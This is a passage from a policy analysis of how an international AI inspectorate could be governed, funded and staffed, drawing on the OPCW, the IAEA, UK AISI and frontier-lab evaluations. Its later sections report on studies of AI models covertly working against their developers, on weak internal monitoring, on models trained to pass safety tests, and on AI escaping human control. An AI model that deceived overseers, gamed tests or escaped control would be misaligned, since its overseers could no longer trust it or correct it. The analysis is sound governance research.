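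The judgment suggests a second rule, that members may dismiss a head only for stated causes and after independent judges have heard the case. Douglas Scott of the Markland Group, a Canadian organisation concerned with disarmament treaties, proposed three such causes in 2002: corruption, defying the members' directions and exceeding the head's legal powers. He found none of them among the roughly 30 American complaints against Bustani.

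This rule would probably have kept Bustani in office at least until the judges decided. They would have to work much faster than the tribunal, which took almost a year. An AI inspectorate could give a standing panel 60 days to decide and keep the head at work in the meantime, unless the panel ordered a suspension. Automatic suspension would let accusers remove the head temporarily just by filing charges.

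A third protection is a higher voting threshold for dismissal. The table applies four possible thresholds to the vote of April 2002.

| Votes needed for dismissal | Number in April 2002 | Result with 48 in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against (the actual rule) | 37 of 55 | Dismissed |
| Two-thirds, counting abstentions | 66 of 98 | 18 votes short |
| More than half of all members | 73 of 145 | 25 votes short |
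| Two-thirds of all members | 97 of 145 | 49 votes short |

Any of the other three thresholds would have saved Bustani if governments had voted as they did. But the United States would have lobbied the 43 abstainers harder, and 18 of them might have given in. The last threshold is too high, because only 98 members cast a vote or abstained. Even if a court had convicted Bustani of theft, two abstentions among those 98 would have kept him in office. A majority of all members is more practical, since 73 of the 98 could dismiss a head who had lost their support.

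A high voting threshold protects an agency head from dismissal, but it helps opponents block reappointment. Under the IAEA's two-thirds rule, 12 of the 35 Board members could have ended ElBaradei's tenure. If an inspectorate allows second terms, a simple majority should be enough to grant one.

The last option is a ban on later office. It would address the problem with Grossi's candidacy, though it would not have helped Bustani or ElBaradei. A narrow ban would bar the head from standing for another international post while in office and for two years afterwards. A wider one would also cover government jobs, so that the head's own country could not offer one as a reward. The wider ban would discourage career diplomats, who often expect to return to their foreign ministries, as Bustani did, and the inspectorate would probably have to pay a generous pension. Either ban would matter most if the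 head were limited to a single term, because a head who cannot be reappointed has more reason to think about the next job.

### The case for a head whom states can remove

Mahley told the special session that an organisation's management "must have the support of its membership to survive and thrive". He had an interest in saying so, but the point is serious because a head needs governments to open their sites, pay their dues and act on the findings, and a court cannot order them to trust anyone. The tribunal's reasoning deals mostly with the chief officer as an employee, but *Casenote*, a commentary on the judgment, notes that this is only one side of the position.

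The objection is stronger for AI because an inspectorate without the United States or China would have little to inspect. Neither is likely to sign an agreement that could leave it facing a hostile or incompetent head for seven years. If such a head took office anyway, a government that could not lawfully remove them might leave the agreement. One draft AI agreement contains a recall clause, presumably to address this worry.

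The founders could instead give the great powers more say over who gets the job and less over how long that person keeps it. The United States and China could each have a veto over the appointment, so that anyone who took office would have the acceptance of both. Vetoes could leave the post vacant, as the contest for UN secretary-general shows. The inspectorate could reduce that risk by starting the search a year early, as the OPCW in effect did, and by letting the outgoing head stay until a successor arrived.

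The founders could also allow dismissal without misconduct, but only if the United States, China and a majority of all members agreed. Neither country could then force out a head over the other's objection, as the United States did in 2002 when China voted to keep Bustani. But the two might unite against a head who had reported violations by both. Founders who feared this more than a walkout should insist that dismissal require a stated cause and a hearing, though the two governments would then be less likely to sign.

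Neither arrangement would stop a government from applying financial pressure instead. If Bustani had won the vote, the United States could still have withheld its remaining €6 million.

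## The OPCW's 2026 funding crisis and how inspectorates are paid for

In November 2026 the OPCW was short of much more than the €6 million at stake in 2002. On Friday 20 November its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff by email that the United States, its largest contributor, had not paid its full contribution for the year. The following Monday she told the members' annual conference that the OPCW was in a "precarious situation", Deutsch reported. RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) put the unpaid contributions at about €20 million, nearly a quarter of the budget. Dallafior had ordered every unit of the secretariat to pause operations from 1 December while it took stock and revised its plans for 2027.

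She also warned that the OPCW might stop operations from 1 January to avoid taking on new financial obligations, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026). The two dates probably refer to a short pause and then a longer halt if the money did not arrive.

The United States was not the only state in arrears. Its assessed contribution for 2026 was €17.6 million, according to the OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025), so even if it had paid nothing, other members must have owed at least €2.4 million. A year earlier, 32 of the 193 members were behind on their payments.

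Two articles from October 2026 suggest that the United States withheld the money deliberately. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, wrote that two leading nonproliferation agencies were affected, although the State Department had credited both with advancing American security. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, warned that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Late payment alone would not prove intent. The United States has paid many international organisations late in the calendar year since the 1980s, partly because its fiscal year begins in October.

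### The work at risk

Deutsch reported that the OPCW might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. In their November 2025 budget decision, member states said that voluntary contributions should pay for most of this work and set aside only €438,498 in a special fund (OPCW, 2025). Canada welcomed the draft budget because it did not raise total spending, but acknowledged that assessed contributions could not fully cover the Syria fund.

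The OPCW received some gifts, but they were small. Spain gave €300,000 for the Syria missions in November 2026 (Alsaidi, 2026, *Spain allocates €300,000 to support OPCW missions in Syria*). Denmark gave more than €800,000 for the OPCW's work, according to a press release listed in Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*. Together, the two gifts would cover about 5.5% of a €20 million gap.

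The OPCW was already visiting chemical plants less often. Its members approved 210 visits for 2026, compared with the 241 a year it had carried out until a few years earlier, as India (2025) complained. The members planned to return to 241 in 2027, but that plan may not survive, because the Executive Council decided on the draft 2027 budget on 7 October, more than six weeks before Dallafior announced the pause.

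Closing the whole OPCW for December would have saved only about a third of the missing money, since its 2026 budget was €82.9 million, or about €6.9 million a month. Had it spent at an even pace, it would have used about €76 million by the end of November, after receiving roughly €63 million. Its reserve for such shortfalls, the Working Capital Fund, has a target of only €8–9 million, which is less than the difference. The OPCW must therefore have spent more slowly than planned or found money elsewhere.

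A late payment may not undo the damage, even if it is made in full. The OPCW classes money that comes too late to spend in the intended year as part of a "cash surplus". For 2023 this surplus was €3.4 million, and the members had to approve an exception before the OPCW could put it towards security, Syria and later budgets. If the United States paid its 2026 dues in 2027, the OPCW could not go back and carry out the inspections it had cancelled.

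### How states' shares are set

The OPCW bases its assessed contributions on the scale that the UN General Assembly sets every three years. The scale depends mainly on national income, with reductions for poor and heavily indebted countries. No state pays more than 22% of the total or less than 0.001%. The OPCW raises every share between those limits by about 1% to make up for the few UN members that do not belong to it.

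| Member | Share of assessed contributions | Amount for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.0% | €17.6 million |
| China | 20.2% | €16.2 million |
| Japan | 7.0% | €5.6 million |
| Germany | 5.8% | €4.6 million |
| Britain | 4.0% | €3.2 million |
| The other 188 members together | 41.0% | €32.8 million |

The 31 states at the bottom of the scale pay €800 each. The 183 members outside the top ten together contribute €21.8 million, not much more than the United States alone. They could not easily cover a missing American payment, since each would have to pay about 80% more.

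An AI inspectorate that copied this scale would get 42% of its money from the United States and China, the two countries it most needed to inspect. If one defaulted, the inspectorate would depend more on the other. If the United States paid the OPCW nothing in 2026 and everyone else paid in full, China would supply 26% of the contributions received. American politicians who disliked an AI inspectorate could withhold US payments, then point out that China had become its largest funder.

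The founders could reduce the risk by lowering the maximum share of the budget that any one member pays. If neither the United States nor China could pay more than 10%, a default by either would do less than half as much harm. But the other members' contributions would have to rise by 38% to replace the money, and many would object to paying more so that inspectors could watch the two leading AI powers.

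### The penalty for not paying

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the main penalty for not paying is the loss of a member's vote once its arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years. For the United States, that threshold is about €35 million. A member that had always paid could miss about two years' bills before losing its vote, and could keep the vote indefinitely by paying just enough to stay below the threshold. The members can waive the penalty if they accept that the failure to pay was beyond the state's control.

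Losing its vote would not matter much to a large payer anyway. The American vote did not change the outcome of Bustani's dismissal, and the United States could have put the same pressure on other members without a vote.

Stronger penalties for nonpayment are hard to design because an inspectorate that stopped inspecting a state in arrears would reward it. A government that wanted fewer inspections could then get them by withholding money, without refusing a visit or openly breaking the agreement.

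An AI agreement could instead suspend a non-paying state's right to read reports about other countries, sit on the governing board or nominate candidates for jobs. Losing the reports would probably hurt most, because a government would join largely to learn what its rivals were doing. A state that lost access might leave the agreement, so the members would have to use this penalty carefully against the United States or China.

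Some governments treat their dues as a fixed obligation. Global Affairs Canada, the country's foreign ministry, describes its OPCW payment in *Grants and Contributions* as "a legally binding obligation of membership" and as non-discretionary spending. The United States has the same obligation under the Convention, but Congress must appropriate the money each year, and the administration may then be slow to release it.

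### What a missing 22% does to an inspectorate

Most of an inspectorate's costs are for staff, who have contracts and cannot be dismissed as soon as a payment is late. The OPCW employs about 500 people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*. If each earned the $8,200 a month that the OPCW offered returning inspectors in 2023, salaries would cost about $49 million a year, more than half its budget, before pensions and other benefits. Many support staff presumably earn less and senior officials more.

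An inspectorate with a budget of €100 million might spend €75 million on staff and €25 million on flights, equipment, laboratory work and the other costs of inspections. If a member that owes 22% of the budget pays nothing and the inspectorate keeps all its staff, its money for inspection costs other than staff falls by 88%, from €25 million to €3 million.

The result depends on how much of the budget goes on staff.

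| Staff costs, as a share of the budget | Operating money before the default | Operating money after it | Cut in operating money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | €40 million | €18 million | 55% |
| 70% | €30 million | €8 million | 73% |
| 75% | €25 million | €3 million | 88% |
| 80% | €20 million | None, and €2 million short for salaries | 100% |

With staff costs at 75%, the inspectorate would be paying nearly all its inspectors to stay at headquarters. Cutting every cost by 22% would make more sense if the default were likely to last, but dismissals take time and often require compensation. An AI inspectorate would also struggle to rehire the inspectors it dismissed, because companies would quickly hire people who could read training code, and few would return a year later if a government paid its arrears.

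The timing of a shortfall also matters. An inspectorate that knew in January that €22 million would not come could leave vacancies open and plan fewer visits. If it learned this at the end of November, even spending nothing in December would save only €8.3 million. Members could help by paying before the year begins, but OPCW contributions are due on the first day of the year or within 30 days of receiving the bill, whichever is later, so states don't have to pay in advance.

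### Frozen budgets and directed gifts at the IAEA

The IAEA has a similar rule on arrears and a much larger budget. In the mid-2020s its regular budget was a little over €400 million a year. Somewhat less than two-fifths of this, roughly €160 million, was spent on safeguards, meaning inspections and the analysis that supports them. The OPCW budgeted €33.2 million for verification in 2026, about a fifth as much.

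From the mid-1980s, the IAEA's members mostly let its regular budget grow only at about the rate of inflation, with a notable exception in 2003. Meanwhile, the agency had to inspect more nuclear material and look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones.

The OPCW has often had to accept a stricter rule, zero nominal growth, which keeps the budget the same in euros while prices rise. With inflation at 3% a year, a budget frozen for ten years loses about a quarter of its purchasing power. In 2021 Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, told members that after a decade of such losses the OPCW could not maintain its programmes on these budgets, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. The members allowed a limited inflation adjustment in 2022–23. By October 2025 Canada was again welcoming a draft budget with zero nominal growth.

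A frozen budget would damage an AI inspectorate much faster if the number of sites kept growing. Suppose it could visit every large cluster once a year at first, and the number of clusters then doubled every two years. After six years there would be eight times as many clusters, and the same staff could visit each only once every eight years. Better monitoring devices might make up some of the difference.

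The IAEA fills part of its funding gap with voluntary contributions, which donors can usually reserve for particular projects. It initially relied on these to check Iran's compliance with the 2015 nuclear deal, work that cost about €9 million a year. This let the agency respond quickly without reopening its whole budget. But a donor can decline to renew a contribution at any time without going into arrears, and can choose which country or technology receives extra attention.

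The same donors can also supply equipment, which they could use to spy, a risk that UNSCOM also faced. An AI inspectorate with a frozen budget would find it harder to refuse free monitoring software from the United States, and China could then reasonably object to letting that software into its data centres.

### Charging the inspected state

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a state that owns chemical weapons pay for their destruction and, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise, for its verification. This seems fair because the state created the problem, and it spares members with no weapons from paying more when another state declares a large stockpile.

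These payments, however, now provide almost none of the OPCW's income. It expected only €247,835 from them in 2026, or 0.3% of its budget, now that states have destroyed the large stockpiles they had declared. Some members had not paid even these bills. Inspections of ordinary chemical plants continue indefinitely and are funded by assessed contributions.

Some states cannot pay at all. When Syria gave up its declared weapons after joining the Convention in 2013, an adviser to the OPCW's Director-General said "the Syrians are broke", according to Firstpost. Other members paid instead, and the United States gave the most. If the OPCW had insisted that Syria pay, it might have delayed the removal of the weapons.

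The United States and China could afford to pay for AI inspections, but charging them would give them more leverage than the UN scale does. Suppose an inspectorate divided its costs according to the number of AI chips each member declared, and the United States had 60% of them. If it defaulted, the inspectorate would lose 60% of its budget, nearly three times the share it could lose under the UN scale's 22% ceiling. Each state would have a financial reason to declare fewer chips, in addition to any strategic one.

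The inspectorate could require each state to deposit a year's costs in advance. The state could still bargain each time the deposit came due, but the inspectors would have a year's warning.

### A reserve or an endowment

A reserve gives an inspectorate time to adapt or to persuade a contributor that has stopped paying to resume. The OPCW's target of €8–9 million covers a little over five weeks of its spending. It would need €35 million, roughly four times that target, to replace the American contribution for two years, which is about how long a member can go without paying before it risks losing its vote. The hypothetical inspectorate with a €100 million budget would need €44 million to cover the same gap.

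An endowment is a larger fund that pays out its investment returns indefinitely. If it could safely spend 4% of its value each year, the same inspectorate would need €550 million to permanently replace a contributor that pays 22% of its budget, or €2.5 billion to do without contributions. Governments or philanthropists would have to provide this money before the inspectorate had shown that it worked.

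Either fund would give the secretariat leverage, because it could keep operating for a time without a large payer's approval. This would protect honest findings, but also waste and bad management. Governments that had seen the complaints about Bustani's budgets would want to keep some control over spending. The founders could address this by having the reserve released automatically when a payment is more than, say, 90 days late, and requiring the members' approval for any other use.

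The country holding the reserve would also gain leverage, because it could freeze the money, as governments had frozen the Iraqi assets that partly funded UNSCOM. An AI inspectorate would be wise to spread its reserve across several countries and currencies. It would also need a rule for refilling the reserve, since a large contributor could otherwise wait for it to run out.

### A levy on chips, computing or developers

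The AI industry could easily pay for an inspectorate. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres for AI. At that rate, they spent the equivalent of the OPCW's 2026 budget, about $91 million, every two hours, and the IAEA's annual regular budget about every ten hours. A levy of 0.1% on the four companies' capital spending would have raised about $400 million, more than four times the OPCW's budget.

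The organisers of a levy would have to choose what to charge for, and each choice would give someone different leverage over the inspectorate.

| What the levy is on | How it could work | Who would gain leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of AI chips | A percentage of the price, paid by the designer or manufacturer | A few chip companies and the governments that regulate them |
| Computing capacity | An annual fee for each chip in the inspectorate's register | Operators of the largest clusters |
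| Developers | A fee based on revenue or on spending on large training runs | The companies whose models and records inspectors examine |

A levy on chip sales would be the easiest to collect because a handful of companies design and make nearly all the advanced chips. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, a 0.1% levy would be $31 per chip, and sales of about 2.9 million chips would raise $91 million. But if the agreement succeeded in limiting the growth of computing, this income would fall while the inspectorate still had to watch all the chips already installed. An annual fee on registered chips would be steadier, although it would give operators a reason to hide some of them.

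A levy on developers would tie the inspectorate's income most closely to the companies it examined. A leading developer might threaten to move its training runs, and therefore its fees, to a country outside the agreement. Companies would probably also ask for a say in how the inspectorate spent their money. American drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of new medicines since 1992. The agency negotiates the programme with the industry every five years before Congress renews it. The fees have let the FDA hire more reviewers, but critics argue that they have made it too attentive to the companies' wish for speed.

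Founders could limit the companies' influence by fixing the rate in the agreement and putting the money into a common fund, so that no inspector's budget depended on any one company. They could also put income above an agreed limit into the reserve. This would help the inspectorate through a bad year for chip sales and give it no reason to treat the largest developers gently to raise more revenue.

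Who collects the levy may matter as much as what is levied. If governments collected it and passed it on, the United States could withhold it, as it can a contribution. AI companies could instead pay the inspectorate directly. An international scheme that compensates victims of oil tanker spills is funded this way. It bills companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, and their governments report the amounts. The United States has never joined the scheme and runs its own fund, and it would probably be at least as reluctant to let an international inspectorate charge its AI companies.

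## How governments recruit AI experts

An inspectorate would have to hire people whom AI companies also want. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI companies at $500,000 to $3 million. By these figures, the best-paid inspectors earn about a quarter as much as the lowest-paid of these engineers.

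They cite no source for either range, but the one for inspectors looks about right. In 2023 the OPCW offered returning inspectors $8,200 a month, or about $98,000 a year. UN salaries are usually free of national income tax, so the gap in take-home pay is somewhat narrower than it looks. The range for engineers is harder to confirm, because much of their pay is in shares whose value changes. In 2025 AI companies commonly advertised research posts at more than $300,000 before shares, so $500,000 for a senior engineer is plausible, though probably few people earn $3 million.

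### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has made one of the most serious attempts to hire AI experts into government. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and advises ministers, has more than 100 technical staff. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023 with £100 million, and by 2025 it was spending about £66 million a year. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead a governance team at OpenAI, and other leaders came from Google DeepMind, Oxford University and the intelligence agency GCHQ.

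UK AISI pays technical staff more than ordinary civil servants by adding an allowance to their salaries. Its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*, sets out the scale.

| Level | Civil service salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 |
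| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

At $1.33 to the pound, the top package of £145,000 is worth about $193,000, well above the inspectors' range but less than 40% of $500,000. An earlier advertisement, which Jobijoba reposted, offered the same maximum with a lower salary and a larger allowance.

AISI therefore has to attract people with something other than money. It advertises early access to unreleased models, freedom from product deadlines, opportunities to publish and a direct line to the prime minister's office. Geoffrey Irving, who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, became a research director there in 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that coordination over AI was important and under-resourced. Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, he called it his favourite job so far.

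An international inspectorate could offer a similar allowance more easily than similar work. Its inspectors could not publish what they found in a company's code, and they would spend much of their time checking records instead of doing research. They might still value the chance to make an agreement between rival powers work, but nobody has tested how many AI researchers that would attract.

According to UK AISI's *Careers*, the institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas, although non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. But national security vetting limits whom it can hire. The two lower levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. The institute partly avoids this limit by not requiring these checks for some posts. An international inspectorate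 could not skip them for its code specialists, because all of them would see secrets.

Money does not guarantee quick recruitment. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, a separate British government unit that builds AI tools for the civil service, spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the year to March 2025. Its department attributed the underspending mainly to recruitment delays, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report. In June 2025 the unit had 46 employees instead of the promised 70.

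### How long the experts stay

Several of AISI's early leaders stayed for only a few years. Nitarshan Rajkumar, one of its founders, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Irving left for family reasons after about two years to start a nonprofit research group in California, and planned to stay on as an adviser. By November 2026, the institute listed Yarin Gal as a former research director and had replaced its director, Oliver Ilott, with Adam Beaumont. Beaumont had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, which reported the change.

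How long a few leaders stayed is a poor guide to turnover among more than 100 technical staff, but an inspectorate would be unwise to assume its best-known recruits would stay much longer than two years. If they took a six-month introductory course like the IAEA's, they would spend a quarter of that time in training. The inspectorate could give experienced researchers a shorter course and pair them with career inspectors who knew how to question staff and secure evidence.

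Irving's experience also bears on whether experts lose their skills after leaving a company. He had expected most useful safety research to need access that only a developer's staff have, but he came to think he was wrong. He still accepted that some work is easiest to do inside companies, such as research that needs full-scale reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) or complete access to the internals of the newest models. This is a problem for an inspectorate, because its code specialists would have to understand this kind of work.

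### The European Union and the United States

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is closer to an inspectorate than AISI is, because AISI depends on companies' cooperation. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines. In 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, so it did not necessarily have more technical experts than AISI.

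The Commission normally hires only EU citizens, which excludes most of the American, British and Chinese specialists who might apply. It can buy in some of the expertise it lacks. The AI Act lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

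The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, has had far less money than its British counterpart, AISI. Congress allowed up to $10 million for it in 2024, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. The cap on ordinary federal salaries was $195,200 in 2025, about the same as AISI's ceiling, although CAISI competes more directly with the American companies that pay the most. In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone could download those models, so the evaluation showed that a small public body can test a released model, but not that it can inspect a developer's unreleased models and training records.

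Some of the American institute's senior people later took posts connected with the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI before becoming the institute's head of AI safety, recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Such a move is not improper, but if an international inspector did the same, a rival government would ask whether the inspector had been lenient with the company beforehand.

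### What METR could judge at Anthropic

AI companies have also let outside experts see confidential material. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed several risk reports by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. These reviews are probably the closest equivalent to an inspector's assessment of a frontier developer, although Anthropic chose to allow them.

In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. The reviewers worked only from the report's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording but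 none of their conclusions.

The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They could judge whether the report's evidence supported its conclusion, and they found that evidence far from adequate to rule out misalignment confidently. They also saw examples, omitted from the public version, that suggested the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. But they could not check the report against the company's underlying records, and they were not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk.

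METR got much more access soon afterwards. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to treat a METR team much like employees. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

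Wider access made METR's judgement better informed but harder for others to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had seen the evidence, were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

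This problem would be worse for an inspectorate, because governments would have to decide whether to accuse a rival based on evidence they could not read. The agreement should at least deny companies and their governments any veto over findings. It could let them propose redactions, have a panel from several countries rule on them, and allow a few cleared officials from each member state to read the unredacted version.

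Expertise cannot remove all the uncertainty either. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether advanced AI might try to escape human control. Companies report test results, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. An inspector assessing this risk therefore uses judgement, as METR did, and another competent inspector might disagree.

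### Higher pay and its limits

The most obvious remedy is to pay specialists outside the UN salary scales. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund already set their own salaries. Paying each of the 20 code specialists in the earlier invented example $500,000 would cost $10 million a year, about 9% of a €100 million budget. Paying them $3 million each would cost $60 million, more than half the budget. An inspectorate could therefore afford to match the bottom of the companies' range but not the top.

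AISI's record suggests that the inspectorate might not need to match even the bottom of that range. A smaller allowance would save money and cause less resentment among inspectors on ordinary pay. Any large premium also creates a conflict of interest, because specialists who could not earn as much elsewhere in public service would have a strong reason to please whoever renewed their contracts. A single, non-renewable term would reduce this pressure.

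Even if the inspectorate paid higher salaries, researchers who left a company would still lose any shares that had not yet vested, or become their own. A researcher who lost $2 million in shares this way would need more than ten years' pay at AISI's top rate to make up the loss. The inspectorate would do better to recruit people whose shares have already vested, or university researchers who have none.

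The inspectorate would then have to make recruits sell their shares. Anthropic thinks evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. An inspectorate should ban holdings in every AI developer and the main chip companies, because a finding against one company could raise the value of its rivals. Recruits might struggle to sell shares in a private company, and putting the shares in a trust would not remove the conflict of interest if recruits knew what the trust held. US officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict can postpone tax on their gains, and members of an AI agreement could offer inspectors the same concession.

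### Fellowships and company secondments

An inspectorate could also offer researchers year-long fellowships. These would bring in current knowledge and suit people unwilling to give up their careers. But a fellow who expected to return to a company would have a reason not to offend it, and might tell it what they had learned about its competitors. University researchers would be safer, though many of them also hope to work for the companies one day.

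Companies could second the most up-to-date experts to the inspectorate and save it their salaries. But this would recreate UNSCOM's problem, with inspectors tied to companies instead of governments. Suppose a seconded engineer kept $2 million in the employer's shares. If a finding cut the share price by a tenth, the engineer would lose $200,000, more than AISI's top annual pay package. Sending the engineer only to other companies would not remove the conflict of interest, because a finding against a competitor might raise the value of the same shares.

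Both groups would be more useful for work that did not involve company secrets, such as training permanent inspectors, designing tests and building software for analysing records. An inspectorate might also consult them on general technical questions, as long as it did not tell them which site had prompted the question.

Recruits who come from AI developers need a separate rule. Curi notes that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Such a recruit may know better than anyone where the former employer keeps its records, but could be too friendly or too hostile towards former colleagues. An inspectorate could bar recruits from inspecting a former employer for, say, three years. If six of its 20 code specialists had recently worked for the same developer, the other 14 could still inspect that developer.

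Serving inspectors should have to report any job discussion with a company they inspect and immediately stop inspecting it. Otherwise a company could influence an inspection just by hinting at an offer. A waiting period would not prevent this, because it would apply only after the inspector had left.

### Contracted laboratories

An inspectorate could hire organisations like METR instead of individual experts. OpenAI has made a similar choice. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether the company's models could covertly work against their developers.

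The terms show how an inspected company can influence what outsiders publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. An inspectorate could adopt this last rule, since governments would find a recorded refusal useful even without the underlying information.

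Contractors have commercial interests too. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part of the arrangement closely resembled contract work for OpenAI, and cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Any laboratory hoping for such a sale, or for its next contract, would have a reason to be lenient. An inspectorate could bar its contractors from taking money from AI developers during the contract and for a period before and after it, but this would exclude many of the best-qualified contractors.

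METR has said it takes no funding from frontier companies, yet critics still doubt its independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a building that hosts some of those employees. A treaty could give inspectors a right of access that no company could withdraw. The social ties would be much harder to avoid, because the research community is small.

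Outside laboratories also give thieves another place to look for company secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to the account it uses for public models, and in May attackers probed its systems, including through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes no sensitive information was reached and has since spent more on security. Keeping the most sensitive work at the inspected site would reduce this risk for contractors too.

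### Which tasks need scarce experts

The inspectorate could also need fewer experts if it used ordinary technicians wherever possible. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, separates audits of data centres and chips from the evaluation of models, which he expects bodies like AISI to carry out. In one audit method he describes, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve it in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns nothing about the computation, so someone who knows little about AI could run the test once experts had designed it.

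| Inspection task | Who could do it |
|---|---|
| Count chips, check serial numbers and look for tampering | Technicians with a few months' training |
| Test whether declared chips are busy | Technicians using automated tools |
| Compare power use and network traffic with declared work | Electrical and data-centre engineers |
| Repeat a sample of logged computations | Cluster engineers, with AI specialists for unexplained results |
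| Look for banned methods in training code | Machine-learning researchers |
| Judge whether a model is dangerous | Experienced AI evaluators, with biologists or security specialists where needed |

Only the last two tasks would need scarce AI experts throughout. Companies would have less reason to outbid the inspectorate for technicians, but technicians would have their own conflicts of interest, since many might later want jobs with data-centre operators or chip suppliers. Rotating them between sites and sending them in pairs would help.

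A small core of experts would also be vulnerable to companies hiring them away. If companies hired five of the 20 code specialists, the inspectorate would lose a quarter of its ability to read code without any company breaking a rule about access. A company under suspicion might hire specialists to weaken the inspectorate. The inspectorate could guard against this with a roster of replacements like UNMOVIC's, made up of former specialists and university researchers.

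The number of experts needed also depends on what the agreement restricts. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model just before release is not enough, because serious dangers may arise while a company uses the model internally, and may depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Checking for those dangers would take specialists working inside each developer for months. If the agreement only limited the number of chips, technicians could do most of the checking, but those dangers would go uninspected.

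## Three current designs for AI inspectors

Researchers who have proposed AI inspectorates disagree about who should employ the inspectors. Under the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published for MIRI in November 2025, American and Chinese inspectors and the staff of a new technical body would approve training runs in every member state. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, propose placing inspectors from the two countries inside frontier AI companies, an arrangement they call whole-lab inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would create a permanent international organisation modelled on the OPCW.

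| | MIRI draft treaty | Whole-lab inspection | Uppsala organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employs the inspectors | The US and China, or a technical body they control | The US and China | A new international organisation |
| Who can refuse or remove them | The host and the requesting state must both accept a challenge team; the US and China can recall the Director-General | Not specified | Not specified; any member could refuse an inspector under OPCW rules |
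| Who pays | The US and China | Not specified | Not specified; all members under OPCW rules |
| What they may see | Training code and data, records of chip use, researchers in interviews | Company communications, work logs, code and computing records | Mainly data collected remotely; access on site not settled |

### An agreement that two governments control

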